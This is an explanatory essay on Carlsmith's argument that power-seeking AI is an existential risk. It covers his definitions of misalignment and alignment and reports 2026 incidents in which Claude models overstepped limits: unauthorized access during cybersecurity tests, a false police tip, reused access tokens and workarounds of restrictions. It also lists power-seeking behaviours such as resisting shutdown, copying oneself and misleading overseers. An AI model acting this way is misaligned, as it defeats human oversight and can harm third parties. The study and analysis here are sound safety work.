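# Power-seeking as misaligned behavior on some inputs in Carlsmith's six-premise argument about AI risk

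## The six premises and the AI systems they concern

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* is a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on whether advanced AI systems might permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Carlsmith made it public in April 2021, while he was working at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization. He defines an existential risk as the risk of an event that could destroy humanity's entire future potential, most obviously extinction, but perhaps also a permanent loss of control over the future. The report sets out a six-premise argument whose conclusion is such a catastrophe, and gives Carlsmith's estimate of how likely each premise is.

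*Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (Carlsmith, 2021) was part of Open Philanthropy's "Worldview Investigations" project, but Carlsmith presented it as his own rough views, not the organization's. A commenter doubted that a six-step argument with a probability on every step could produce much insight. Carlsmith replied that he had the humbler aim of formulating and evaluating an argument that he and others already took seriously, and to which people were already devoting a lot of resources. He used numbers that others could dispute one premise at a time, which is much harder to do with a phrase like "significant probability".

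In March 2023, Carlsmith announced an edited version of his report, less than half as long, for the Oxford University Press volume *Essays on Longtermism* (*Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*). The philosopher David Thorstad, one of the volume's editors, has since become a critic of the argument. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he still treats it as a leading formulation of the case for concern, though he thinks its main support fails.

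### The argument

By 2070, according to Carlsmith's argument:

1. It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems, which are AI systems with advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that never seek power in misaligned ways on the inputs they actually receive than to build APS systems that do so on at least one of those inputs and are still superficially attractive to deploy.
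4. Some deployed APS systems will receive such inputs and seek power on them, and together these systems will do more than $1 trillion of damage (in 2021 dollars).
5. This power-seeking will grow in scale until it has permanently disempowered more or less all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Here, "misaligned" behavior is behavior that the designers did not intend and that arises from a problem with the system's objectives rather than from incompetence or a mistake. A system is superficially attractive to deploy if it appears useful and well behaved enough that some decision-makers will want to use it.

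Carlsmith makes every premise conditional on the ones before it. For example, the probability for premise 2 is the probability of strong incentives given that APS systems are feasible. Someone who thinks that nobody will manage to build such systems by 2070 should give premise 1 a low probability, then assume that somebody has managed it when estimating the other five. Otherwise the same doubt lowers several of the probabilities. Multiplying the six conditional probabilities gives the probability that all the premises are true, which Carlsmith put at about 5% in 2021 and above 10% a year later.

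Different objections apply to different premises. Thorstad notes that technical skepticism about AI bears on premise 1, while questions about what disempowerment would consist in bear on premise 5. Premise 6 is a claim about value, and some philosophers would deny it. They might argue that the world is no worse when people who might have lived never come to exist, or that humanity's artificial or posthuman successors would be wiser and more numerous than we are. Thorstad himself challenges the difficulty of alignment (premise 3) and harmful power-seeking (premise 4), because defenders support both with the claim that power is useful for a wide variety of goals.

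Refuting a premise would not rule out the catastrophe. In the discussion under his announcement, Carlsmith named two ways it could happen that the premises don't cover. People might build a dangerous APS system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, and a system that nobody found attractive to deploy might escape anyway.

### What makes a system an APS system

A system has advanced capabilities if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, when performed at a high level, confer significant power in today's world. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. He deliberately sets this bar lower than "human-level AI" or "superintelligence". A system could meet it in one domain and be mediocre in the rest, and many smaller systems working together can count as one. He acknowledges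 that the definition includes some systems too weak to threaten humanity even in large numbers. He was looking for a necessary condition for danger, and he doubts that any capability threshold would also be sufficient.

Agentic planning is making and executing plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world. Carlsmith's standard for it is familiar human thinking, such as working out a trip from New York to San Francisco and then taking it, or considering the safest way to cut down a tree and then cutting it down. The planner has a model of what its possible actions would cause, and it picks an action whose results rate highly by some set of criteria, which are its objectives. These objectives can be complicated, can change with circumstances, and don't have to be written in the system's code. The system can run any algorithm, as long as what it does resembles planning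 closely enough that we can predict its behavior by treating it as a planner, as we do with people.

Some quite narrow programs meet this definition. MuZero, a DeepMind AI system, plans by learning a model of a game such as chess, Go or an Atari title and using that model to choose its moves. AlphaGo, the company's earlier Go program, also plans. A thermostat reliably brings about a certain temperature but does nothing close to consulting a model of the world, so Carlsmith excluded it, along with forest fires and balls rolling down hills. He was undecided about AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft with flexible strategies over long stretches of time, because he could not tell from its play whether it represented the long-term consequences of its moves.

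Language models are harder to classify. Suppose someone gives a model like GPT-3, which OpenAI trained to predict text, the opening words "The following is a statement of an excellent business plan", and the model continues with a very good one. Generating a plan does not by itself make the model an agentic planner. It would have to write the plan to promote some objective of its own, as an entrepreneur does to get a company going. The model might still plan in some less visible way while it composes its answer, and Carlsmith points out that the answer need not reveal this. Carlsmith keeps the distinction in a later essay about the conditions under which AI systems would seek power, which says that a language model might be capable of certain forms of planning even though no planning process drives its output.

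A planner has strategic awareness if its models are broad and accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over humans and the real-world environment. As a loose test, Carlsmith suggests that the system should be able to answer, about as well as humans can, questions such as what would happen if it had more computing power or if it tried to stop humans from turning it off. It should also plan with the same models it uses to answer them.

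AlphaGo and MuZero fail this test because they model only the games they play. Self-driving cars, as Carlsmith understood them in 2021, combined something like a road map with short-term predictions of traffic, which is also far too narrow. A language model might fail for a different reason, because it could contain a good deal of information about computing power and off-switches from its training text without using it in any plan.

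These examples are dated. In 2021 Carlsmith thought that AI systems lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness, or both. By the time of the later essay, he judged that existing AI agents already met many of the conditions on agency and motivation that he had come to see as prerequisites for power-seeking. Those conditions overlap with planning and strategic awareness, but they also require the system to carry out its plans and to care about consequences over a long enough period for gaining power to be worthwhile.

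### Where power-seeking comes in

Carlsmith uses "power" to mean, roughly, anything useful in a given environment to many kinds of agents, whatever their goals, such as money, computing resources, energy, infrastructure and social influence. He singles it out because other kinds of failure tend to stay within bounds. In a March 2022 talk hosted by Harvard Effective Altruism, he compared a plane crash, after which the plane just lies there, and a nuclear meltdown, whose contamination is hard to clean up but does not resist cleanup. An AI system that sought power would work against the people trying to correct it.

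None of the three APS properties includes any such effort. A system could outperform every human chemist, plan its experiments months ahead and understand what it could do with a stolen data center, yet never try to steal one. In the same talk, Carlsmith said the worry about power-seeking requires planning and strategic awareness. These enable a system to notice incentives to seek power and respond to them, "if those incentives in fact arise".

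Premises 1 and 2, on feasibility and incentives, could therefore both be true even if all APS systems were harmless. Power-seeking first appears in premise 3, as something a system does on certain inputs. An input is information that reaches the system through the channels its designers intended, such as a text prompt. Under premise 3, a system counts as a misaligned power-seeker if it seeks power in a misaligned way on even one input that it will actually receive. Carlsmith adds in premise 4 that some systems do receive such inputs after deployment, and that enormous harm follows.

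A system is deployed when it leaves development and testing and gains influence on the world. The influence can be indirect, for instance when humans follow the system's instructions. Carlsmith treats deployment as a single moment for simplicity, although he knows that release is often gradual. OpenAI, for example, first gave a few people access to GPT-3 and then offered it more widely through an interface that the company still controlled. If a system breaks out of its training environment and gains influence on its own, Carlsmith calls this "unintentional deployment".

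In an older picture of AI risk, power-seeking follows from intelligence combined with almost any goal. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, imagined an AI whose only final goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. He argued that almost any sufficiently intelligent agent is likely to protect its own existence and keep its goals from changing, because both help it achieve its final goal, whatever that is. He drew on Stephen Omohundro's work on "basic drives", tendencies that an advanced AI will have unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

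Carlsmith tries not to rely on several assumptions that often accompany this picture: that an APS system maximizes expected utility, that AI capabilities rise sharply within a short time (a "fast take-off"), and that a single AI dominates the rest. Maximizing expected utility would mean always choosing the action with the best average outcome on one consistent scale of value. The trillion dollars of damage in premise 4 is a total across systems, and Carlsmith thinks the misaligned behavior of many uncoordinated systems could add up to a catastrophe that no one deployment caused.

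Dropping the assumption of a dominant AI makes the argument apply to more possible futures, but it also makes an AI's behavior harder to predict. Carlsmith explains in the later essay that a superintelligence that could take over the world very easily and by many different routes would need only a modest use for the result to prefer a takeover to its best alternative. An AI with poorer chances would have to consider the consequences of failure and how well it could do by cooperating. Predicting its behavior then requires looking at its particular options and motives, because the general usefulness of power is much weaker evidence of what it would do.

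A reader who wants to assess the argument has to make the following judgments, roughly in this order:

1. Whether a given behavior is misaligned power-seeking at all, or is instead an error, or a use of power that the designers intended.
2. Which inputs matter: every input that the physical world allows, or only those that the system will in fact receive.
3. How reliably strategic planning in pursuit of a problematic objective leads to power-seeking on some of those inputs.
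4. What tests can reveal about a real system's behavior on inputs that it will meet only after deployment.
5. Whether people will have strong incentives to build APS systems once they can.
6. Whether decision-makers will deploy systems that go on to seek power in misaligned ways, and whether the damage will exceed $1 trillion.
7. How probable each premise is given the earlier ones, including those on disempowerment and existential catastrophe, and what the six probabilities come to when multiplied.

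## Deciding whether a behavior counts as misaligned power-seeking

Carlsmith defines misaligned power-seeking as active efforts by an AI system to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend, arising from problems with the system's objectives. Anyone applying this definition to a particular piece of behavior has three things to find out:

1. Did the designers intend the behavior?
2. If they did not, did it come from the system's objectives, or from an error or a lack of ability?
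3. Was it an effort to gain or keep power?

Behavior is misaligned if it is unintended and comes from the system's objectives, but most of Carlsmith's argument concerns only misaligned behavior that is also power-seeking. It makes sense to ask first whether the behavior was intended, because people will want some AI systems to gain power, such as a system that a company builds to earn money. Carlsmith points out that even systems with good objectives have incentives to seek power, and that those objectives can determine which ways of seeking it are acceptable.

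Suppose a designer builds an AI system to make money on the stock market, and it loses money because it wrongly expected a share price to rise. The loss is unintended, but the behavior is not misaligned, because the system was trying to do what the designer wanted and did it badly. An employee who gives a bad presentation fails in the same way. An employee who steals from the company may be very good at the job but is trying to do the wrong thing. Carlsmith regards this mixture of competence and wrong aims as typical of misaligned behavior. He compares it to a heat-seeking missile that pursues the wrong target, not to a nuclear plant that melts down. An AI system that stole from its company would also be seeking power, since money is a form of power.

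In another of his examples, an AI system runs an electrical grid, and its designers intend it to supply both town A and town B. Because of a flaw in its objectives, it supplies only town A during certain storms. This behavior is misaligned and could do a lot of harm in town B, but the system doesn't try to gain or keep influence. It would be seeking power if it hacked into other computers to work out better ways of supplying town A, or if it resisted attempts to remove it from the grid.

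The hardest of the examples, which Carlsmith credits to the researcher Ben Garfinkel, is a robot police officer that pins down the wrong person but otherwise obeys human instructions. Carlsmith offers it as misaligned power-seeking that is not very worrying, but he doesn't say why the robot chose the wrong person, and whether its behavior is misaligned depends on the reason. If its camera confused two people, the robot made an error like the stock trader's, which is not misalignment. The behavior is misaligned if it resulted from what the robot was trying to achieve, for instance because training had rewarded it for the number of arrests. Physical control over a person is a kind of power, so in that version the answers to all three questions point to misaligned power-seeking. The robot still lets go when told to, which limits the harm. Carlsmith deliberately did not narrow his definition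 to exclude such cases, so a system can meet it without being dangerous. The amount of damage becomes relevant only in premise 4.

### Was the behavior unintended?

Carlsmith leaves the word "intended" vague, but he assumes that designers generally do not intend their systems to lie, steal money, harm humans, or resist being shut down through the appropriate channels. That assumption covers much of the behavior he worries about, so classifying a clear case, such as a system that empties its owner's bank account, does not require a theory of intention.

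It is less clear how intending a result relates to foreseeing it. Unforeseen behavior can be intended, since AlphaGo's designers did not foresee each of its moves but did intend it to play well. Now suppose a designer thinks her system will quite likely seek power in ways she doesn't want, and she deploys it anyway. Carlsmith counts the power-seeking as unintended, while admitting that this choice "isn't particularly principled". One could object that we often blame people for results they knowingly brought about, almost as if they had intended them. But the argument depends on Carlsmith's choice, because some people may deploy a system they suspect is dangerous, expecting to profit from it or fearing that a competitor will go first. If foreseeing a result were enough for intending it, the argument would not cover these reckless deployments, and a disaster that somebody had foreseen would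 not count as misalignment.

Other behavior happens on inputs that no designer considered, such as a robot's reaction to an asteroid impact. Carlsmith thinks the question of whether the designers intended that reaction may not have an answer, and suggests asking instead whether they would have wanted it. He does not use "unwanted" as his general test, because too many features of AI systems are unwanted in some sense. Somebody might want AlphaStar, the StarCraft program, to play even better than it does, or to help them find love, but its failure to do so is not misalignment. What designers would have wanted can also depend on how much we imagine them to know and how long we imagine them thinking. Designers can avoid some of this uncertainty by forming an intention that covers even inputs they haven't thought of. For example, they can decide in advance that the system should shut down in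 a controlled way, or ask a human for guidance, whenever it receives an input they did not intend it to handle.

A system can be aligned even if its designers' intentions are bad. Carlsmith imagines Bob, who wants as many paperclips as possible and builds Fred, who wants the same. Fred is fully aligned with Bob as long as Fred keeps trying to maximize paperclips, even when doing so kills Bob. By the same reasoning, a system that seizes power because its owner built it to do so is not misaligned. Carlsmith's argument doesn't cover that case, though the outcome might be terrible.

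### Published standards as a record of intention

AI companies now publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave, and outsiders can compare a model's behavior with them. OpenAI announced a major revision of its description, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version centers on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

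A document of this kind helps us decide whose intentions count. Carlsmith refers to "designers", but a modern language model takes instructions from several parties. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. A "chain of command" determines which instructions apply when they conflict. If a user asks for something a developer has prohibited, we can look up whose instruction OpenAI wants the model to follow.

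The Spec is also fairly definite about several kinds of power-seeking. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the model must actively support oversight, correction and shutdown, and must not get around a prohibition by delegating the action or taking it indirectly. OpenAI also wants the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation or test. An OpenAI model that copied itself to another server to avoid a shutdown would therefore clearly be acting against the company's intentions.

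The standard is much less definite when instructions don't cover a situation. OpenAI then wants its models to exercise good judgment while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. In a sense, OpenAI therefore has an intention about every possible input, including the asteroid, but we would have to exercise the same judgment ourselves to tell whether the model had done what OpenAI wanted. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and so are little help with difficult cases, where a reader trying to classify a behavior would most want it.

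Anthropic's constitution is a written set of principles meant to guide how its Claude models behave. Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. It is easy to check a behavior against a rule, but the rules may not cover the case at hand. A description of good character applies to nearly everything, though honest readers can more easily disagree about what it requires.

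OpenAI acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully meet the Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters. OpenAI therefore expects some departures from the Spec in models that people already use. By Carlsmith's convention, these departures are unintended even though OpenAI foresees them.

So published standards make it easier to decide whether a behavior was intended, mainly when the companies have thought about that behavior. They do little to show why a model departed from what its makers wanted, and OpenAI's now does less than before in one respect. Mowshowitz notes that the old Spec listed misaligned goals and execution errors as separate sources of risk, while the new one has a single category for failures that originate with the model. He would like to keep the distinction. A company trying to protect its users can perhaps manage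 without it, since both kinds of failure can hurt people, but Carlsmith's definition of misalignment depends on it.

### Did it come from the system's objectives?

Carlsmith admits that he has no rigorous account of how to attribute unintended behavior to objectives rather than other problems, and he doubts that the distinction will always be deep or easy to draw. He relies on the intuitive notion for now.

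The stock trader buys shares because it falsely believes their price will rise. Given that belief, its owner would have been better off if it had been trying to lose money, because then it would have sold. So even this system was, in a sense, trying to do something its owner didn't want. Carlsmith answers that calling the trader aligned requires a common-sense view of the whole combination of objectives and abilities that its owner had in mind.

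One way to investigate a real case is to correct the system's information and see whether its behavior changes. With an accurate forecast, the trader would have made money. The grid system could know that town B has no electricity and still send all the power to town A. The test is helpful but not conclusive, because new information can also change behavior that wasn't a mistake, as when an employee stops stealing after hearing about the security cameras.

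Anthropic did something similar in a September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In July, the company had called the incidents closer to operational failures because the models kept referring to the real internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. It then reran parts of the incidents with altered evidence and examined the models' internal activity. In at least one case, stronger evidence that the internet was real did not meaningfully change the model's behavior until that evidence became unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favored continuing, and had kept pursuing their tasks even when this could lead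 to harm. It now calls both tendencies misalignment.

Anthropic thus classified the same behavior in two ways within about six weeks. It has since said that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. The case also raises a deeper problem for Carlsmith's definition. If a system holds a false belief partly because the belief lets it finish its task, then its error and its objectives both contribute to the behavior, and there may be no clear answer as to which of them caused it.

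Some philosophers define misalignment by a system's goals instead of its behavior. Thorstad cites Richard Ngo and Adam Bales, who call goals misaligned if they are undesirable from a human perspective. Applying that definition requires finding out what a system's goals are, which is hardly easier than tracing an action back to a goal. Thorstad adds that some degree of misalignment would be unsurprising, since a system that cared slightly too much about humans drinking green tea would qualify. He thinks much of this carries over to definitions based on behavior, and it does seem to apply to Carlsmith's. We can infer very little about how dangerous a system is from the fact that it sometimes behaves in misaligned ways.

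### Was it an effort to gain or keep power?

Carlsmith lists many behaviors that would be examples of power-seeking when unintended. They include breaking out of a contained environment, hacking, getting access to money or computing resources, making backup copies, gaining unauthorized sources of information or channels of influence, impersonating humans, misleading humans about the system's goals, and resisting attempts to monitor the system, retrain it or shut it off.

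The behaviors on the list could serve power-seeking, but we still have to ask why the system engaged in them. We can't answer that just by checking whether it gained power. If every human operator fled the storm, the grid system would be left in sole charge even though it hadn't tried to be. A system that tried to lock its operators out would be seeking power even if it failed.

Under Carlsmith's definition, a system can be seeking power even if it is only trying to finish its task, because he is mainly concerned with power as a means to something else. The system does not need to value power for its own sake or have a secret long-term plan. The grid system, for example, hacks into other computers only to supply town A, but it is still seeking power.

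But if a system doesn't have to want power for its own sake, and power is anything useful to many kinds of agents, then many small acts count as power-seeking. Carlsmith suggests thinking of power as the number of options an agent has, and says that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading term. Opening a locked file gives a system an option it didn't have before. Carlsmith doesn't require the advantage to last beyond the immediate task, and his list includes hacking without any condition on what the system does with its access afterwards. Requiring a lasting advantage would fit the ordinary meaning of "power" better and exclude many trivial cases.

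### Doing without the word "alignment"

Attributing behavior to objectives is very uncertain, so Carlsmith suggests that, if necessary, we could stop talking about alignment and focus on unintended behavior, perhaps of a suitably agentic kind, or simply on catastrophic behavior, whatever its source. We would then not have to decide whether the police robot's behavior came from poor vision or from bad objectives.

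Counting all unintended behavior as misaligned would mainly weaken the case for premise 3, the claim that it will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in misaligned ways. Carlsmith expects trouble mainly because a system planning in pursuit of a problematic objective will usually find power useful for achieving it. If an AI trader overestimates a share price, its losses are unintended, but they give it no motive to stop its owner from switching it off. It would therefore be easy to show that AI systems often go wrong, but much harder to show from this that they would seek power. Counting only agentic behavior would restore some of the connection to power-seeking, but it would also bring back much of the original difficulty, because we would again be explaining what a system did by what it was trying to achieve.

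Carlsmith considers the term "catastrophic behavior" too broad, because not every catastrophic behavior scales the way power-seeking does, and too narrow, because power-seeking can matter without being catastrophic on its own. For instance, a system might seek power while still in development, or as one of many systems, none of them dominant. The term also describes the outcome the argument is supposed to predict. Carlsmith accepts that we could discuss AI catastrophes without mentioning agency or objectives, but we would still need a reason to expect them, and he thinks the usefulness of power is the strongest one. He is open to restating that reason in terms of how trained behavior carries over to new situations. In 2021 he felt that the argument was strongest when it relied on planning in pursuit of objectives.

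### Cases from Anthropic's tests

The labels companies use do not settle how to classify real behavior. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* presented six reports on "unexpected or concerning" behavior, a description that could fit an error as well as a problem with objectives. A few weeks later, Anthropic used the more cautious phrase "unintended model actions" in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers four kinds of behavior: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using URL shorteners to get around limits in Claude's web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity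 incidents.

The best-known case is a false tip to the Philadelphia police. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on an assignment to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It filled out the tip form on a police site about unsolved murders, writing "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the site contained no description of the perpetrator. The tip was marked as spam in the site's records, and nobody forwarded it to the police.

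The false tip seems to have been unintended, although someone reading Claude's instructions literally could say that it did as it was told. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told Claude not to open or log in to accounts, buy anything, give out personal data or send anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. Still, inventing a witness statement in a murder case is a lie, which Carlsmith assumes designers do not intend, and one could well call it destructive. Anthropic itself classes the case as one in which Claude submitted a form when it should not have.

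It is harder to say whether the tip came from Claude's objectives. The model may have made an error of understanding, treating the form as an exercise and writing what people usually write in such forms without registering that a detective might read it. Or it may have understood well enough but given more weight to completing an example task than to honesty or the people affected, which would be a problem with its objectives. We can't tell which from the invented description, because a model could make one up in either case. It would help to know whether Claude would still have sent the tip if the page had stated prominently that officers read every one.

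The case for calling the tip power-seeking is weak. Claude did pose as a human witness, and impersonating humans is on Carlsmith's list. It also asked the police to get in touch, which could, at a stretch, be read as an attempt to gain influence. But there is no sign that the tip would have given Claude money, access or control, or that Claude was trying to get any. The most plausible classification is that the behavior was unintended and possibly misaligned, but not power-seeking.

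Anthropic's cases of restricted data come closer. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, mentions that Claude reused access tokens, credentials that let a program use a service. Anthropic says most of the behaviors it reported are forms of "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. If Claude recognized the restriction and still worked around it, its behavior was unintended and probably misaligned. Even if the assigned task was harmless, Claude would have given too little weight to the limits on how to carry it out, and for Carlsmith those limits can be part of a system's objectives. If Claude thought it was allowed to use the token, it made a mistake about permission.

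Even if Claude did know better, it is unclear whether it was seeking power. It gained an unauthorized source of information, which is on Carlsmith's list, and it did so to complete its task, just as the grid system might hack into computers to supply town A. But the grid system would be adding to its general computing resources, while Claude may have wanted one set of data and had no use for the access afterwards. Competent readers could agree on all the facts and still disagree, because they might differ on how much of an advantage counts as power.

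Running commands on somebody else's server is the clearest candidate of the four, since it gives a system some control over a machine it has no right to use, but the judgment depends more on the facts here than in the other cases. A single command to retrieve a file is much like reusing the token, whereas installing a program to preserve access for later would be power-seeking on almost any reading. Anthropic withheld the organizations' names and some details of each case, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in the organizations' systems, so outsiders have less evidence to judge by. Using the URL shorteners is the weakest candidate. It gave Claude more options by extending what it could fetch, but a definition of power-seeking that includes it will also include much behavior that nobody has reason to fear.

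## Choosing the inputs, and how much then has to be shown

Whether a system as a whole counts as aligned or misaligned depends on which inputs we consider. Carlsmith defines two standards. A system is fully PS-aligned ("PS" for power-seeking) if it shows no misaligned power-seeking on any input compatible with the basic physical conditions of our universe. It is practically PS-aligned if it shows none on any input it will in fact receive.

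Carlsmith counts an enormous range of inputs as physically possible, including a nuclear bomb, an asteroid ten kilometers wide and a bolt of lightning all striking the same bridge in Indiana in the same millisecond. He excludes changes in the laws of physics. He also excludes direct tampering with the system, such as rewriting its weights, because a soldier can be loyal even if brain surgery would make him a traitor. A fully aligned system can still do harm by mistake, since errors don't count as misalignment.

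Practical alignment depends on both the system and its inputs. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Evan Hubinger, in which designers train an AI to find its way out of mazes. If a green arrow marks the exit in every training maze, the AI may learn to look for green arrows instead of exits. The same AI would then be practically aligned for someone who uses it only in mazes with an arrow at the exit, but practically misaligned for someone whose mazes have arrows in other places, because it would go past the exit to look for an arrow.

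Whether an AI system ever receives an input that leads it to seek power can depend on where it is used. Suppose a system that runs an electrical grid takes over other computers only when a storm makes its calculations too slow and it detects idle machines on its network. One power company runs it on a closed network with no other machines, so this situation never comes up. Another connects it to the office network, and the first big storm gives it an input on which it seeks power in misaligned ways.

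So a system can be practically PS-aligned by luck. If the second company went out of business before the storm season, its system would never receive a bad input, even though nobody had made it safer. Full alignment guarantees practical alignment without anyone having to predict or control what the system will encounter. Carlsmith's premise 3 refers to the inputs that systems would encounter if deployed, so a developer can't make a dangerous system count as aligned by not deploying it.

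### The designers' two tasks

Carlsmith divides achieving practical PS-alignment into two tasks. The designers have to make sure that the objectives the system pursues on some set of inputs X don't lead to misaligned power-seeking. They and other decision-makers then have to restrict the inputs the system receives to X.

The larger X is, the less they have to restrict the system's inputs. If X included every physically possible input, the system would be fully PS-aligned and they could let it receive anything. At the other extreme, X might consist of a few hundred hand-checked prompts. The system would then be nearly useless, but it would still be practically PS-aligned as long as nobody sent it a different prompt, however bad its objectives were on other inputs.

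Designers may be able to enlarge X even if they can't control a system's objectives very precisely. Carlsmith suggests aiming for objectives that concern only the near future, since a system with such objectives has less use for power that takes years to become useful. Designers could also build specialized systems. A system that is good at cancer research, but not at hacking or persuasion, has fewer opportunities to gain power and more reason to make do with what humans give it. He sees problems with both ideas, because people will want AI systems to run companies and carry out other long-term projects, and a system good only at biology could still design a virus.

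People can keep the inputs within X by controlling the system's circumstances, for example by running it on a computer without internet access or making sure it would lose more than it gained by lying. Carlsmith compares this to hiring a contractor, Bob, who wants money for himself. The arrangement works because the employer pays Bob, doesn't give him access to the company's bank account, and can rely on the law to discourage theft. But if Bob were a much better hacker, he might get into the account without the employer finding out. A precaution that keeps one system's inputs within X may therefore fail with a more capable system.

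Some inputs can make a system more capable. An AI that learns while it works might find out how to break into bank accounts and could then consider plans that were previously useless to it. Designers can limit this by fixing the system's weights after training, though Carlsmith expects people will also want systems that remember and learn. The world changes too, partly because of what the system does. If deployment gives a system real influence, its situation differs from anything in training, and a sophisticated system might recognize the difference.

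In the 2025 essay on the conditions for power-seeking, Carlsmith describes similar work as "motivation control", shaping what an AI wants, and "option control", shaping what it can do. He thinks discussions of alignment have focused too much on the extremes: AIs that we could trust with any amount of power, and restrictions that would hold however bad an AI's motives were. Human societies depend on a mixture of making crime difficult and teaching children that it is wrong, and both affect the crime rate.

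Option control fits awkwardly with the 2021 definition of an input as information that reaches the system through its intended channels. An unlocked server is an opportunity even if the system has received no information about it. In another 2025 essay, *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith uses "inputs" more broadly to cover an AI's whole situation, including its environment, its history and the actions open to it. In this broader sense, locking the server changes the input.

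### Shared values, good intentions and unlimited power

An AI system can be PS-aligned without sharing human values. Carlsmith points out that a house-cleaning robot or a financial manager doesn't need to know its user's preferences about politics or romantic partners. Nick Bostrom set a higher standard for superintelligence in a 2015 talk that Carlsmith quotes. He argued that such a system would sooner or later escape any confinement, so it has to share our values and therefore be on our side.

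Another standard is intent alignment. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that an AI is "intent aligned" if it is trying to do what we want it to do. As Carlsmith explains the idea, the AI has to have something like a hypothesis about what the user wants, whether apples or oranges, and act on that. An AI that wants as many apples as possible isn't intent aligned just because its user happens to want the same.

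A cleaning robot that cares about clean floors but not at all about its owner's wishes would fail Christiano's test. It could still be practically PS-aligned, or even fully PS-aligned if no physically possible situation would lead it to seek power to keep the floors clean. Carlsmith considers intent alignment a promising route to full alignment but doesn't assume it is the only one. For that route to work, the motive would also have to hold in new situations, because an assistant that tries to do what its user wants in ordinary conversations might try to do something else once it controlled a factory.

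The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes a much more demanding standard in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*. If an AI would do something terrible if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose, Yudkowsky thinks we should treat this as a bug, even if the AI is nowhere near having such power. He compares it to NASA discovering that its software would crash, and blow up a rocket's engines, whenever four planets lined up. Although no such alignment was due for a hundred years, the engineers would still conclude that the program had a serious flaw, which this case had happened to expose.

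Full PS-alignment covers every physically possible situation, but only for the system with the capabilities it actually has. Carlsmith doubts that we can generally say what an all-powerful version of an agent would do. He doesn't think there is a single omnipotent version of himself, let alone of MuZero or the Coca-Cola Company. He prefers to ask how a system's behavior would change under a particular process of improvement, such as a certain kind of retraining. A system is not fully aligned if some input would lead it to improve itself in misaligned ways. If designers make it more capable by retraining it, they have to assess it again.

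Yudkowsky has a practical reason for going further. We can't be very confident about the limits of an advanced agent's abilities, so he doesn't want its safety to depend on our guesses about them. He allows restrictions, such as housing the hardware in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, but only as a second line of defense. Under Carlsmith's definition of practical PS-alignment, though, such a cage could be the main reason a system counts as aligned.

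### Four claims about power-seeking

People who worry about power-seeking AI could be making any of several claims. Here are four, with the strongest first:

1. Nearly all capable agents seek power in nearly all situations.
2. Most capable agents seek power by default.
3. This system will seek power in misaligned ways on at least one input that it receives.
4. This system would seek power in misaligned ways on at least one physically possible input.

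Any input that a system receives is physically possible, so a system that is practically PS-misaligned cannot be fully PS-aligned. The general claims about capable agents don't strictly imply anything about a particular system, which could be an exception. But if nearly all capable agents sought power in nearly all situations, we could be almost certain that a given agent would seek power at some point in a long deployment.

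A system can be practically PS-misaligned without having a universal drive for power. An assistant could answer a million questions without any sign of seeking power and still be practically PS-misaligned because it will seek power on the next one, where doing so is unusually easy or useful. The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom Carlsmith cites, has objected that there is no law of complex systems that intelligent agents must become ruthless conquistadors. That is a good reply to someone who thinks power-seeking comes with intelligence, but it doesn't rule out a system seeking power in a rare situation.

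Under the same definition, a system is practically PS-aligned only if it behaves acceptably on every input it receives, so showing that a system is aligned takes more than showing that it is misaligned, for which one bad input is enough. This matters for premise 3, which compares how hard it is to build the two kinds of system and doesn't require any particular system to be misaligned.

The claim about inputs a system will receive is much stronger than the claim about possible inputs, and it depends on many more facts. We would have to know who will use the system, what they will connect it to, how closely they will watch it and how long they will keep it running. This explains why Carlsmith is less confident about the stronger claim. His best guess is that full PS-alignment will be very difficult, especially if developers keep searching for systems that perform well, without understanding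 them deeply or controlling their objectives directly. He finds practical PS-alignment harder to judge, because it depends on how a system's abilities and objectives interact with its circumstances, and he gave premise 3 a probability of 40%.

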